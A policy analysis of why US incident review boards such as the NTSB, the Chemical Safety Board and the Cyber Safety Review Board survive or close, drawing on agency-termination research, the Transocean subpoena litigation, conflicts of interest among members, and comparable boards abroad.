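A total like this is hard to interpret, because some agencies could have closed at any time in 50 years and others in only one or two. Researchers therefore estimate the hazard rate, the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. Lewis's main analysis covered 6,477 years of agency life, so 251 closures average about 3.9 per cent a year.

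If an agency's yearly risk of ending is a constant h, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n. With a risk of 4 per cent, that chance is 66 per cent for ten years, 44 per cent for 20 and 13 per cent for 50.

In practice, an agency's risk of being terminated varies. Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the yearly risk without assuming how that risk changes with age. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action. The risk was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, probably because an agency's defenders then had no branch they could use to protect it. A new majority in the House made little difference by itself.

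An agency faced the highest risk of termination after a complete reversal, when one party had controlled the government when it was created and the other party now controlled all of it. Lewis calculated a 236 per cent increase in risk by adding the separate effects. Effects in a Cox model multiply, so his published coefficients imply a risk nearly five times the normal level.

### A worked example

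Two hypothetical agencies open on the same day, one created by statute and the other by executive order. The statutory agency has a 3 per cent risk of closing in a normal year. The risk rises to 5 per cent when the other party holds only the White House and to 10 per cent when it holds Congress too, which follows Lewis's lower figure for a complete reversal. The agency created by order faces twice the risk in each case.

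| Years | Who holds power | Statute: yearly risk | Statute: chance of still being open at the end | Order: yearly risk | Order: chance of still being open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Founding party | 3% | 89% | 6% | 78% |
| 5–6 | Other party, White House and Congress | 10% | 72% | 20% | 50% |
| 7–8 | Other party, White House only | 5% | 65% | 10% | 40% |
| 9–12 | Founding party | 3% | 57% | 6% | 32% |

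Each chance of survival is the previous one multiplied by the chance of surviving the added years. For the statutory agency, 0.97^4 is 0.89, and 0.89 × 0.90^2 is 0.72. The two years of complete reversal reduce the chance of survival more than the four years before them. If the founding party had stayed in power for all 12 years, the chances would have been 69 per cent for the statutory agency and 48 per cent for the other.

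The Cyber Safety Review Board's history resembles the right-hand side of the table. Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress when President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and Republicans held all three in January 2025. The Chemical Safety Board does not fit the model well. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed its statute, so Lewis's method would count President Trump as a friendly president and President Clinton as an unfriendly one. Clinton's administration did resist funding it, but Trump made six proposals to close it.

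The example also ignores an agency's age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) starts from the idea that creating an agency is risky, because it may defy or bungle its instructions, while closing one is costly and irreversible. Politicians who reason this way would want to see much of an agency's work before closing it. Earlier research by Carpenter on agencies created between 1865 and 1923 found that the risk of closure did not steadily rise or fall with age.

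Carpenter and Lewis also found that tight budgets made closure less likely, which is surprising because governments often say they close agencies to save money. The evidence is mixed, because Lewis's 2002 paper found a weak link between higher unemployment and more closures.

### Which parts of the design matter

A second paper by Lewis, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), estimated how much individual features that limit a president's control lengthened an agency's expected life. It used nearly the same set of agencies, 423 in all.

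The largest effect came from exempting an agency from the reorganisation plans that presidents could once use to close agencies, as Roosevelt did with the Air Safety Board. Lewis advised caution about that result because only one exempt agency had closed, and presidents lost the power in the 1980s. Some agencies, including the NTSB, are exempt from the review in which the White House budget office can change a budget request before Congress sees it. These agencies had close to a 60 per cent chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 20 per cent for others. Agencies with a limit on how many leaders could come from one party were more than twice as likely to last 50 years. Creation by statute raised the chance by 20 to 30 percentage points.

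Fixed terms helped least, raising the chance of survival from about 25 to 35 per cent, and that result was the weakest statistically. Lewis also cites research finding that presidents typically needed only about two years to win control of the National Labor Relations Board by appointing new members. All of his data come from a period when courts still enforced removal protections. Since *Slaughter*, a fixed term does less to restrain a president who wants to remove a member, so the benefit is probably smaller now.

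Agencies run by a single administrator were about three times as likely to survive 50 years as those run by a board or commission, other things being equal. Lewis suggests that critics saw commissions as slow and inefficient, which made them easier targets. But commissions with fixed terms and limits on how many members could come from one party were substantially more durable than other agencies.

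Lewis argues that agencies a president cannot steer end up closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. He assumed this rather than measuring it, because there is no common scale for the policies of hundreds of agencies. His best evidence is indirect. Agencies with fixed terms and party limits lasted longer, even though these features do not make an agency legally harder to abolish. The theory is harder to apply to an incident review board, which makes no policy, although members of Congress may still value findings that do not change with the president.

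### The New Deal agencies

In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) tested Lewis's argument on 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. They chose this group because the bodies all began under the same president, in the same economic crisis and with a friendly Congress, which rules out many other explanations for why some lasted longer. Sixteen were still open in 2007, while more than half had lasted no longer than 12 years.

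The simple averages support Lewis. The 25 bodies created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, and the other 38 lasted 22.8. Among those 38, the eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years. For bodies that still existed, the averages count years up to 2007. But when the researchers accounted for other factors, neither creation by law nor creation by order had a statistically significant effect. With only eight bodies created by order, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It is therefore weak evidence against Lewis, though it shows how much his result may depend on the sample.

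Independence and a board structure each made an agency more likely to close at first, but less likely to close after about 5.5 years for independence and 6.5 years for a board structure. This suggests that a new incident review board could be at greatest risk during the first presidential term after its creation, whatever its statute provides.

Having a fixed end date or budget made no significant difference to how long a body lasted in the full analysis. The eleven bodies that had one lasted 21.6 years on average. Boin and colleagues speculate that opponents may not bother attacking a body that is due to disappear, or that its staff may work harder to prove its worth. An advisory board whose charter expires every two years could benefit in the same way, but only if someone in the department wants to renew it.

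Democratic presidents and Congresses, rather than political opponents, abolished 83 per cent of the bodies that closed. Many of these bodies dealt with mass unemployment and poverty, and their political allies had little reason to keep them once the crisis had passed. An incident review board is less exposed to this risk because accidents keep happening.

### Evidence from parliamentary governments

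A British minister can usually close an agency more easily than an American president can close one that Congress created. *The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) examined Britain's executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These agencies carry out much of the day-to-day work of government departments. The study found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly those that received a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others, and the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better. Agencies that relied less on money from the annual budget had some protection from closure.

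This is discouraging for anyone who hopes good work will keep a board alive. Publicity is a particular problem for an incident review board, which needs it to get its recommendations adopted. However, the study's targets measured services, and good investigations may win support that meeting a target does not.

Scandinavian studies also link agency closures to politics. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traced Swedish executive agencies from 1960 to 2014 and found a considerably higher risk of closure when an ideological opponent of the government was responsible for the agency. *The Politics of Structural Reform*, a thesis on 142 Norwegian agencies between 1980 and 2014, found a much higher risk after a change of government. The effect of political turnover therefore appears in several countries, while the evidence on statutes comes mainly from the United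 States.

### Do strong statutes cause long lives?

Congress is more likely to give a body a statute, fixed terms and its own budget line when grieving families, a powerful industry or both parties support it. The same supporters will defend the body later, so its survival could depend mostly on their support and little on its legal design. If so, giving the NTSB's legal design to a board with few supporters would not make it last as long as the NTSB has.

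Lewis tried to address this objection in his 2004 paper by controlling for the type of work an agency did and for whether different parties held Congress and the White House when it began. The design features still predicted how long agencies lasted. But he acknowledged that the ideal control would have been the strength of an agency's support among the people it serves, and he had no measure of that. The New Deal study partly avoids the problem by comparing bodies that began in similar conditions, and in that comparison the effect of a statute largely disappeared.

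Legal design is one of several possible explanations for how long an agency lasts. Another is density dependence, the theory that an agency's survival depends on how many similar agencies exist. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) applied this theory to American federal agencies.

Part of the statute's effect is probably real, because a president cannot repeal a law alone. The selection objection is stronger for features such as fixed terms and limits on how many members can belong to one party, which do not stop Congress or the president from closing an agency.

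### How far this applies to incident review boards

Both of Lewis's studies excluded purely advisory bodies, so the Cyber Safety Review Board would not have qualified. The NTSB, which would have, has the features that Lewis associates with lasting longer, but one agency's survival cannot confirm a statistical pattern.

There are also too few incident review boards to study separately. Suppose ten boards based on an order each have a 4 per cent risk of closing every year, and ten based on a statute each have a 2 per cent risk. After ten years, on average, about three of the first group and two of the second would have closed. A gap of one or two closures could easily be chance, even though the underlying risk is twice as high for boards based on an order.

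The studies also disagree about what counts as an ending. Lewis ignored transfers of whole agencies and changes of name alone, but counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed. Boin and colleagues counted every merger and split as an ending. Kuipers and two colleagues reviewed this research, examined how such differences affect the findings, and proposed using the term "transitions" instead of the language of life and death.

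The definition of termination matters for incident review boards because much of the damage to them happens without a closure. Lewis counted the Office of Technology Assessment as terminated in 1995, although its statute is still in force. A board would normally count as surviving even if it lost its quorum or, like the Chemical Safety Board, waited seven years for its first appropriation. The statutory committees whose members the Department of Homeland Security dismissed in January 2025 would also count as surviving.

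## How much does the power to compel evidence matter?

The power to compel evidence matters most when a company has a good reason to withhold it, and even then a court fight over a subpoena can take years. The National Transportation Safety Board and the Chemical Safety Board both have this power. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not, but it was able to complete its most influential review because Microsoft cooperated. There is little sign that subpoena power keeps a board open, or that companies angered by a subpoena get a board closed.

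### How a board enforces a subpoena

An incident review board issues administrative subpoenas, which an agency can send without first asking a judge. Someone who ignores one usually faces no penalty at first. The government has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the recipient can ask the same court to cancel it. The recipient risks being held in contempt only after defying the judge's order.

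A judge will generally enforce the subpoena if the agency has statutory authority to issue it, the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry, and the demand is not too broad or burdensome. Judge Reavley (2014) noted in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* that the government's initial burden of proof is "minimal". Once the government meets it, the recipient must rebut the case. Relevance is hard to dispute after a fatal accident, so a determined company is likely to attack the board's authority instead.

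| Board | Can it compel evidence? | Who goes to court if a company refuses? | Can claimants use its findings in a damages suit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes | The NTSB | No |
| Chemical Safety Board | Yes | The Justice Department, in the Transocean case | No |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | Nobody | No statute prevented it |

### The Deepwater Horizon subpoenas

On April 20, 2010, gas and oil burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, causing an explosion and fire that killed eleven people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The Chemical Safety Board sent the rig's owner, Transocean, five subpoenas for written answers and records, including documents that the company's own investigators had gathered. Transocean complied only in part. After almost a year of trying to persuade it, the government went to court in October 2011.

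Transocean argued that the board had no authority over the accident. The Clean Air Act lets the board investigate releases into the air from a "stationary source", and the company said its rig was a vessel instead because it could move under its own power. Transocean also cited a sentence that bars the board from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate". It read the words after the comma as describing all marine oil spills, which would mean the Chemical Safety Board could not investigate any of them.

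A district judge ordered Transocean to comply in spring 2013. The company asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, to suspend the order during its appeal. Three judges refused that July in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (2013). By then the company had resisted for about 31 months, 21 of them in litigation. It had said it had no privacy interest in the documents, many of which were already public, and the judges found it "remarkable" that it was still resisting. They warned that with further delay, the board might lose the chance to prevent another such accident.

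On September 18, 2014, nearly three years after the government filed its case, a different panel of the same court upheld the board's authority on appeal by two votes to one. Reavley pointed out that the Act's definition of a stationary source includes "stationary activities". The rig had stayed over the well for about two months, joined to it by 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) of pipe. He also agreed with the district judge that the board was investigating the gas release and explosion, not the oil spill that followed. He read the disputed sentence as covering only spills that the NTSB could investigate, and found that the NTSB had no authority here because the rig was not transporting anyone or anything. Judge Jones dissented, rejecting the idea that a vessel could be a stationary source.

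The refusal to suspend the order probably mattered more than the final ruling, because Transocean had to hand over documents while the appeal continued. In a statement on the ruling, the Chemical Safety Board's chair, Moure-Eraso (2014), said the board had published the first two volumes of its report in June 2014, three months before the decision. They examined why the blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well, did not stop the flow. The volumes appeared more than four years after the accident, but the subpoena fight cannot explain all of the delay. The EPA's inspector general later described a five-year decline at the board that covered the same period.

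### What the cyber board got by asking

In *Review of the Inaugural Proceedings*, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) reported that more than 80 companies had answered its questions about the Log4j flaw during its first inquiry, but some organisations had refused to help, in whole or in part. The board called Log4j an "easy" case for gaining cooperation because the flaw had affected thousands of organisations, few of which were under investigation for their part in it. It expected less help after an attack on a single organisation with something to hide, so it asked Congress for a limited subpoena power that it would rarely use.

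No subpoena could have compelled some of the Cyber Safety Review Board's witnesses to appear. Representatives of the Chinese government appeared before the board during the Log4j review, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*. Across the first two reviews, about 100 organisations supplied information voluntarily, according to CISA's FAQ.

The Microsoft review was the kind of inquiry the board had worried about, and Microsoft cooperated fully. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the board can rely on goodwill, because Microsoft sells a lot of software to the federal government and so had a reason to help that other companies may lack. Greene finds it easy to imagine a company refusing to meet the board at all, which could prevent a review.

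Herr told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in writing that the board's lack of subpoena power might explain why it never reviewed SolarWinds. He called this speculation and offered another explanation, that a review would have drawn unwelcome attention to the government's own security.

### The Homeland Security Department's proposal

In spring 2023 DHS published draft legislation, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023). The bill would require the board's chair to ask a company for evidence first. If the response was inadequate, the chair could issue a subpoena with the approval of two-thirds of the federal members who voted. Members from outside government could recommend a subpoena but not join the deliberations or the vote. The federal members would have to consider whether further talks might work, whether the company had had enough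 time, and whether a subpoena could disrupt law enforcement, intelligence work or diplomacy.

If a company still refused, the chair could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue. Robert Silvers, then a senior DHS official, expected the board to need the power rarely. He said the NTSB "almost never uses it" because companies cooperate.

The bill would not have let the board subpoena a federal, state or local government. The SolarWinds hackers had broken into federal agencies. In a similar case, the board would still have depended on the affected agencies to volunteer their evidence, and an agency that wanted to hide its mistakes could have refused.

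The bill also left the board inside the department. The Secretary would have appointed every member, and nothing in the text protected members from dismissal. Excluding industry members from the vote addressed the worry about competitors, but it left the decision to officials who answer to the president. After a change of government, the new administration's officials would have decided which companies had to produce evidence. Congress did not pass the bill.

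### The January 2024 hearing

At the same Senate committee's hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the three witnesses what obstacles the board had met without subpoena power and whether it needed that power. None named a company that had refused to help.

Tarah Wheeler said the real answers tended to lie "about three layers deeper" than what the board was probably getting. She recalled a lawyer once telling her to "shut up" while she was trying to stop a data leak. Even so, she wanted the board to become independent, with full-time staff, before it got the power to compel evidence. She compared the existing board to an NTSB whose investigators were the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive.

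Herr wanted the board to have the same subpoena power as the NTSB. He argued that investigators use subpoenas routinely, and that the power is less threatening when held by a body that cannot punish anyone. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a DFRLab brief from his think tank, warned that without subpoenas the board would struggle with hard cases.

John Miller, speaking for the Information Technology Industry Council, thought it was too early to give the board subpoena power. The council represents 80 technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft. A 2022 law already required companies in critical industries to report serious attacks to CISA and let CISA subpoena those that did not, but CISA had not finished the detailed rules. Miller also feared that a subpoena power would make CISA an adversary of the companies it worked with. Even if industry members had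 no vote, he said, the public might still think companies were subpoenaing their competitors.

Herr's reply to the first point was persuasive. He compared an incident report to the label on a folder and the board's work to the contents. Through reports under the 2022 law, the government can learn that an attack happened, but a short notice is unlikely to explain why the company's defences failed. Miller's last point is harder to answer because it concerns how the board looks to outsiders, which new voting rules may not change.

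Miller thought Congress should first try encouraging companies to cooperate, and add subpoenas only if that failed. He wrote in his testimony to the committee that some of the council's members had wanted to help with the Log4j review but had trouble contacting the board. This supports his approach, because the board had not yet shown that it needed to compel evidence if it was missing voluntary help.

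Greene's position, published after the board had lost its members, falls between Herr's and Miller's. He would give the board a limited power to compel evidence, with strict controls that might include approval by appointed officials outside the board. He expects that companies would then cooperate and the board would hardly ever use the power. Outside approval could prevent speculative demands for evidence, but it would give a hostile government another way to block an inquiry. Australia gave its cyber board a limited power to demand documents in 2024. Greene addressed his proposal to the administration, but Congress would probably have to grant the power because, as Reavley wrote, an agency's authority has to come from a statute.

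### Protecting companies that cooperate

A company that opens its records to investigators may fear publicity, lawsuits and regulators. Miller pointed to a case from October 2023, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security.

The department's bill addressed all three fears, but only for evidence that a company supplied voluntarily. Such evidence would have been exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, and from similar state laws. Nobody could have sued a company for sharing documents with the board or used its submission as evidence in court. Regulators could not have acted against a company based on information they had only through the board. They could still have used the information to draft new cybersecurity rules, and prosecutors could have used it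 to pursue the hackers.

Evidence that the board obtained by subpoena would not have had this protection automatically, although the board could have chosen to keep it confidential. Herr called this a clever incentive to volunteer evidence. Miller's members wanted the same protection for volunteered and subpoenaed evidence. Herr has the better argument, because a company with equal protection either way would lose little by waiting for a subpoena. But withholding protection from subpoenaed evidence also gives a company more reason to fight the subpoena if it expects its documents to end up in a lawsuit.

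The rules that keep a board's findings out of damages suits protect companies less than they seem to, because claimants can still demand the underlying documents from them through the courts. Transocean had already produced many of its records in other investigations and lawsuits over the oil spill. The department's bill would likewise have protected only material that a company prepared specifically for the board, leaving its existing records open to claimants. The rules still help investigators, since lawyers have less reason to fight over the wording of a report they cannot use. But Transocean resisted the Chemical Safety Board's Deepwater Horizon inquiry even though the board's findings had this protection throughout.

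Companies also need to trust that information they give one agency will stay there. In late 2024, CISA director Jen Easterly announced that the cyber board's Salt Typhoon review would begin that Friday, according to The Record's *Cyber incident board's Salt Typhoon review to begin within days*. The phone companies feared that CISA would share their information with the board. They worried less about the FBI and the NSA, although both had seats on it.

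The phone companies were wary of the board even though it could not compel anything, so denying a board subpoena power does not necessarily reassure companies. Subpoena power might have eased their fears, because a board that can demand documents openly has less need to get information through its member agencies. It could equally have made them more guarded if they thought talking to CISA would show the board what to demand. Greene's remedy, denying the board special access to what its member agencies learn during an attack, would work with or without subpoena power.

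### Does the power help a board survive?

The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board are still open, and their own statutes and appropriations explain this better than their subpoena power does. The cyber board lacked subpoena power and now has no members, but that power could not have protected its members from dismissal, since the January 2025 memo dismissed committee members whatever their powers.

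There is little evidence that the power creates dangerous enemies either. Transocean fought the Chemical Safety Board for years, but the Trump administration first proposed closing the board more than two years after the final ruling. The White House has publicly objected to the board's cost, duplication and independence from presidential control, not its subpoenas. The White House need not state every motive in a budget request, so an aggrieved company could have played some part.

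The cyber board drew opposition even without the power to compel evidence. Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary of homeland security, called its purge "a great idea" and said the board had been going in the wrong direction, according to CyberScoop. Asking for the power may have lost the board some support, because Garbarino used the request to argue that Congress should first deal with the members' conflicts of interest.

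Subpoena power could help a board indirectly, by producing findings that others value. Trump's intelligence chief cited the Microsoft review, and Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner later called the firing of the board that wrote it perplexing, in a letter published by Wyden's office, but the board did not return. The Chemical Safety Board's budget recovered in 2026 after a disaster in a committee member's district, before the board had published any findings about it.

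A change of government can also weaken a board's power to compel evidence. The Justice Department took the Chemical Safety Board's case against Transocean to court in 2011. If President Obama had lost the 2012 election, a new Attorney General would have inherited the case about two months before the district judge ruled, and could have dropped it. The NTSB can bring such a case itself, which gives it some protection as long as it has enough members to act.

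Delay is a problem even when the government is supportive. The cyber board took about 136 days to review Log4j and aimed to finish later reviews in 120. Transocean held out for about seven times as long as the Log4j review, and for longer than the cyber board's two-year charter. For a board with such deadlines, a subpoena is useful mainly as a threat, and companies will take that threat seriously only if they expect the government to go to court.

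## How do members' conflicts of interest weaken a board?

Conflicts of interest kept several experienced members of the Cyber Safety Review Board out of its most important case, and gave companies and members of Congress a reason to distrust the board. No one has shown that a competitor of Microsoft shaped the board's findings about the company, and the January 2025 memo removed committee members whether or not they had conflicts. The federal officials on the board were the harder problem, because they held most of the votes and sometimes had to judge their own agencies' work.

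### Who had to step aside

In January 2024 all 15 board members had other jobs, eight at federal agencies and seven at private organisations. Silvers, the chair, was a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, and the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google.

In its list of participants in the Microsoft review, the Cyber Safety Review Board described federal members as acting on behalf of their agencies. Private members could not tell their employers what they learned. All members had to report their financial interests, and the department's career ethics lawyers checked for conflicts before each review. According to CISA's FAQ, members had to withdraw from any review that examined their employer's or a competitor's products, or in which they had a financial interest. They could also withdraw from only part of a review.

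The Microsoft review was the first in which members recused themselves. In the podcast interview *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), Silvers explained that Adkins stood aside because Google competes directly with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a think tank and co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, took her place as deputy chair. CrowdStrike was one of the 20 organisations the board consulted, but the ethics lawyers had cleared all the members who took part.

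ProPublica counted six people who stepped aside: Adkins, two other private members, two people from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI. The two agencies each sent one replacement, Jake Braun and Cynthia Kaiser, but nobody replaced the private members. The department declined to say why the officials had withdrawn. An earlier CISA FAQ, marked as a draft, mentions only four recusals but also puts the number of participating members at twelve.

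The other two private members were probably Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks. Both left the board in May 2024, according to Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership*, and neither appears in the list of participants.

### How few votes could decide

Recusals also reduced the number of people needed to make a decision. Under the board's charter, a quorum was a majority of the members who had not recused themselves, and a majority of that quorum could decide an ordinary question.

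| Board | Eligible members | Quorum | Votes that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 members, no recusals | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| 20 members, six recusals | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Microsoft review | 12 | 7 | 4 |

With six of the board's 20 members recused, five people could settle a question. The charter separately required a majority of members to agree to a report. If that meant a majority of the whole board, 11 of the 14 eligible members would have had to agree, and four objectors could have blocked a report. If recused members did not count, eight votes would have been enough.

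Recusals also shifted power towards the government, because an agency could replace a recused official with a colleague, while a recused private member could not send a substitute. Government officials held eight of the board's 15 votes before the Microsoft recusals and eight of 12 afterwards. Under either reading of the rule, they could have approved the report without any votes from private members.

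### Competitors judging competitors

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that it was "probably a mistake" to appoint people to the board who work for competitors of the company under review. He feared that rivals would "make hay out of others' mistakes", according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024). Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said for the record that Microsoft's competitors had taken no part in the findings or recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Shortfalls*.

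Magaziner's answer deals only with voting, but competitors also took part as witnesses. The review's footnotes cite board meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle as the source for its descriptions of their security. Google's executive had no vote, yet Google's account of its systems became part of the standard by which the board judged Microsoft. This was hard to avoid, because a board has to ask companies what they do to learn how an industry works. Smith also accepted all of the review's criticisms, which he probably would not have done if he thought rivals had distorted it.

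Companies might still hesitate to open their records to a board that includes their rivals. A Council on Foreign Relations article, *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, warned that the board could look like a tool for members "to force open the doors of their competitors". Miller told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that some companies in his trade association valued what security firms know about attacks around the world, while others worried that a few firms with seats might favour their own interests.

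MeriTalk reported Garbarino's argument that nobody outside the department could tell whether the safeguards worked, because neither Congress nor the public could see how the board handled recusals. When he asked Smith at the House hearing how the review would affect other companies' willingness to cooperate, Smith said he did not know. No company is known to have refused to help because of who sat on the board, but only one review had tested this before the board lost its members.

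Wheeler's comparison with a crash investigated by Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive was about members' time as much as their loyalty. She told the senators that members with full-time jobs did not have the time, freedom or authority for thorough investigations. She gave the example of a 1935 air crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting, and said a board like this one might have reported that the pilot flew into the ground and advised pilots not to do so again.

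The Microsoft review, which came out 11 weeks later, weakens part of that criticism, because part-time members could evidently do serious work when the company cooperated.

### Officials judging their own agencies

Ethics lawyers could ask a Google executive to sit out a review of Microsoft, but they could not easily ask the same of government officials, because almost any large attack on the government involves the agencies that had seats on the board. For example, CISA and the FBI had both helped respond to the Microsoft intrusion before their representatives joined the review of it.

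The members did fault the government in that review, concluding that federal security rules did not consistently require cloud companies to manage their keys properly. Their last five recommendations mostly concerned FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal use. The Office of Management and Budget had set up FedRAMP, and its representative on the board, Chris DeRusha, helped make those recommendations. His knowledge of the programme was useful, but he was also helping to judge his own office's work.

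SolarWinds is the more serious case. Like Herr, Senator Wyden suspected that the board never examined it because of what a review might reveal about the government, and he spoke to ProPublica of "serious negligence". Silvers replied that others had already studied the attack closely, and that the board should focus on incidents where there was more to learn.

Mayorkas and CISA's director, Jen Easterly, assigned the board to review Log4j instead of SolarWinds, with the White House's agreement. CISA helps civilian agencies protect their networks, so a SolarWinds review would have examined Easterly's own agency. Recusing board members cannot remove a conflict of interest held by the officials who choose the cases.

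Outside oversight did not help much either. In a draft report, the GAO found that the board had not carried out the SolarWinds review and recommended that the department order one. The department objected that this would duplicate earlier work, and the GAO's final report in April 2024 recorded the task as fully implemented. The GAO had accepted as substitutes the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and an unpublished National Security Council review that the GAO had not seen.

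### Keeping the experts without the conflicts

Herr told the senators that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would be too disconnected from the systems it investigated to be useful. People who understand cloud security have usually built, sold or bought it. Greene wrote from experience that members came from the technology industry by design and that this led to frequent recusals.

Under the NTSB's party system, manufacturers supply engineers and facts but do not run the investigation or decide the probable cause. The NTSB can also cut off their access to investigative information. Boeing was a party to the investigation of a panel that blew off a 737 Max 9 in January 2024, and it lost that access in June because it had discussed the case with reporters.

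In written testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Herr urged Congress to let the cyber board bring in outside experts in the same way. He wanted the board to choose them, whereas the department's draft bill would have left the choice to the Secretary. The approach depends on having enough investigators to check what the parties tell them, because a small staff would have to take much of what a manufacturer said on trust. Herr thought five full-time employees were far too few for the cyber board.

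Herr also proposed a board with equal numbers of full-time and part-time members, led by a full-time chair appointed by the president. All members would have an equal vote, including on which cases to take. If six of the ten part-time members on a board of 20 recused themselves, ten of the remaining 14 would have no other employer. Those ten could form a quorum alone and would have less reason to avoid an awkward case. Herr also wanted the board to publish its recusal process and let members recuse themselves separately from the vote to open a case, the investigation or the recommendations.

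Greene proposed letting the board add temporary voting members with the right expertise for each review. At the time, it could add experts but could not easily give them votes. His plan would have filled the three private-sector seats left empty in the Microsoft review, but he did not address the risk that whoever picks temporary members after a case has begun can influence the result. A list of substitutes drawn up in advance, closer to what Herr suggested, would reduce that risk.

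Silvers defended the part-time board as cheaper than a new agency, which he said would take many years to build and draw scarce specialists from the rest of the government. He is probably right about the cost, though the department itself was asking Congress for full-time staff. Full-time members would also remain open to political pressure. Since *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss Herr's chair at will if the board had any executive power.

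### The AI Safety and Security Board

In April 2024, the same month the department published its criticism of Microsoft, Mayorkas appointed the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to another of the department's advisory bodies, the AI Safety and Security Board, which dealt with critical infrastructure such as power grids. Its members also included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as well as public officials and academics.

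These executives had an obvious interest in what the department told infrastructure operators about AI. The conflict mattered less than it would have on an incident review board, because the AI board gave general advice and did not investigate particular companies. If the board had been asked to find out why one company's AI system had failed, almost every executive on it would have been that company's supplier, customer or competitor.

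The board ended less than nine months after Mayorkas named its members, with the January 2025 memo and Trump's revocation of the order it was based on. Its members included some of the most powerful people in the technology industry, but that did not protect it.

### Appointments and old disputes

According to CISA's FAQ, Easterly appointed the cyber board's members in coordination with the department's under secretary for policy. That was Silvers, the board's chair, so he had a say in who joined him. Unlike the NTSB, the board had no limit on how many members could come from one party. Such a limit doesn't address commercial conflicts, but it makes it harder for a new government to dismiss a board as its predecessor's creation.

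Easterly's appointment of Chris Krebs to the board in May 2024 carried a particular political risk. Trump had fired Krebs as head of CISA in November 2020 after Krebs publicly contradicted his claims that the election had been rigged. In April 2025, after returning to office, Trump ordered a review of Krebs's time in government.

There is little evidence that Krebs's presence made the board a target. The January memo would have removed all the board's members even if he had not been one of them. His appointment may have made some officials less willing to revive the board, though they could have done so without inviting him back.

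A party limit would not have prevented the problem, because Trump himself had chosen Krebs to lead CISA. A rule against appointing anyone who had fallen out with a leading politician would have excluded Krebs, but the board would then have lost one of the few people who had run CISA.

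## Have boards in other countries fared better?

Some have, though few have faced a government that wanted to abolish them. The Dutch Safety Board has kept operating through every change of prime minister since 2005. In October 2026 British ministers dropped a plan to abolish England's independent health investigators, after the bill containing it had passed the House of Commons. Australia copied the US Cyber Safety Review Board and fixed several of its faults, but the new board had apparently not opened a review by December 2026. The European Union gave similar work to its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had not carried out a review by May.

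| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints the members | Whose budget pays | Can it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Incident Review Board (Australia) | Act of Parliament, 2024 | Minister for home affairs | Department of Home Affairs | Documents only, and not from government bodies |
| Health Services Safety Investigations Body (England) | Act of Parliament, 2022 | Health Secretary, for the chair and other non-executives | Department of Health and Social Care | Yes |
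| Dutch Safety Board | Act of Parliament, 2004 | The government, by royal decree | A ministry | Yes |
| Cyber incident review mechanism (EU) | EU regulation, 2024 | It has no members | ENISA | No |

### Australia's cyber board

The Australian Government (2024) wrote the Cyber Incident Review Board into the Cyber Security Act 2024. Attacks on the health insurer Medibank and the phone company Optus had put the government under pressure to act, according to The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US*.

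In Australia, the minister, the government's cyber security coordinator, any board member or an affected organisation can refer a case to the board, which must consider every written referral. Hacked companies and board members had no such right in the United States. An Australian review must also wait until the immediate response to the attack is over, a rule Greene wishes the US board had followed during Salt Typhoon.

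Under the act, no one can direct the board, but the minister must approve the terms of reference for each review and can stop the review by refusing. The department must disclose in its annual report how often the minister refused and how many members lost their seats, so a veto becomes public, though possibly not until months later.

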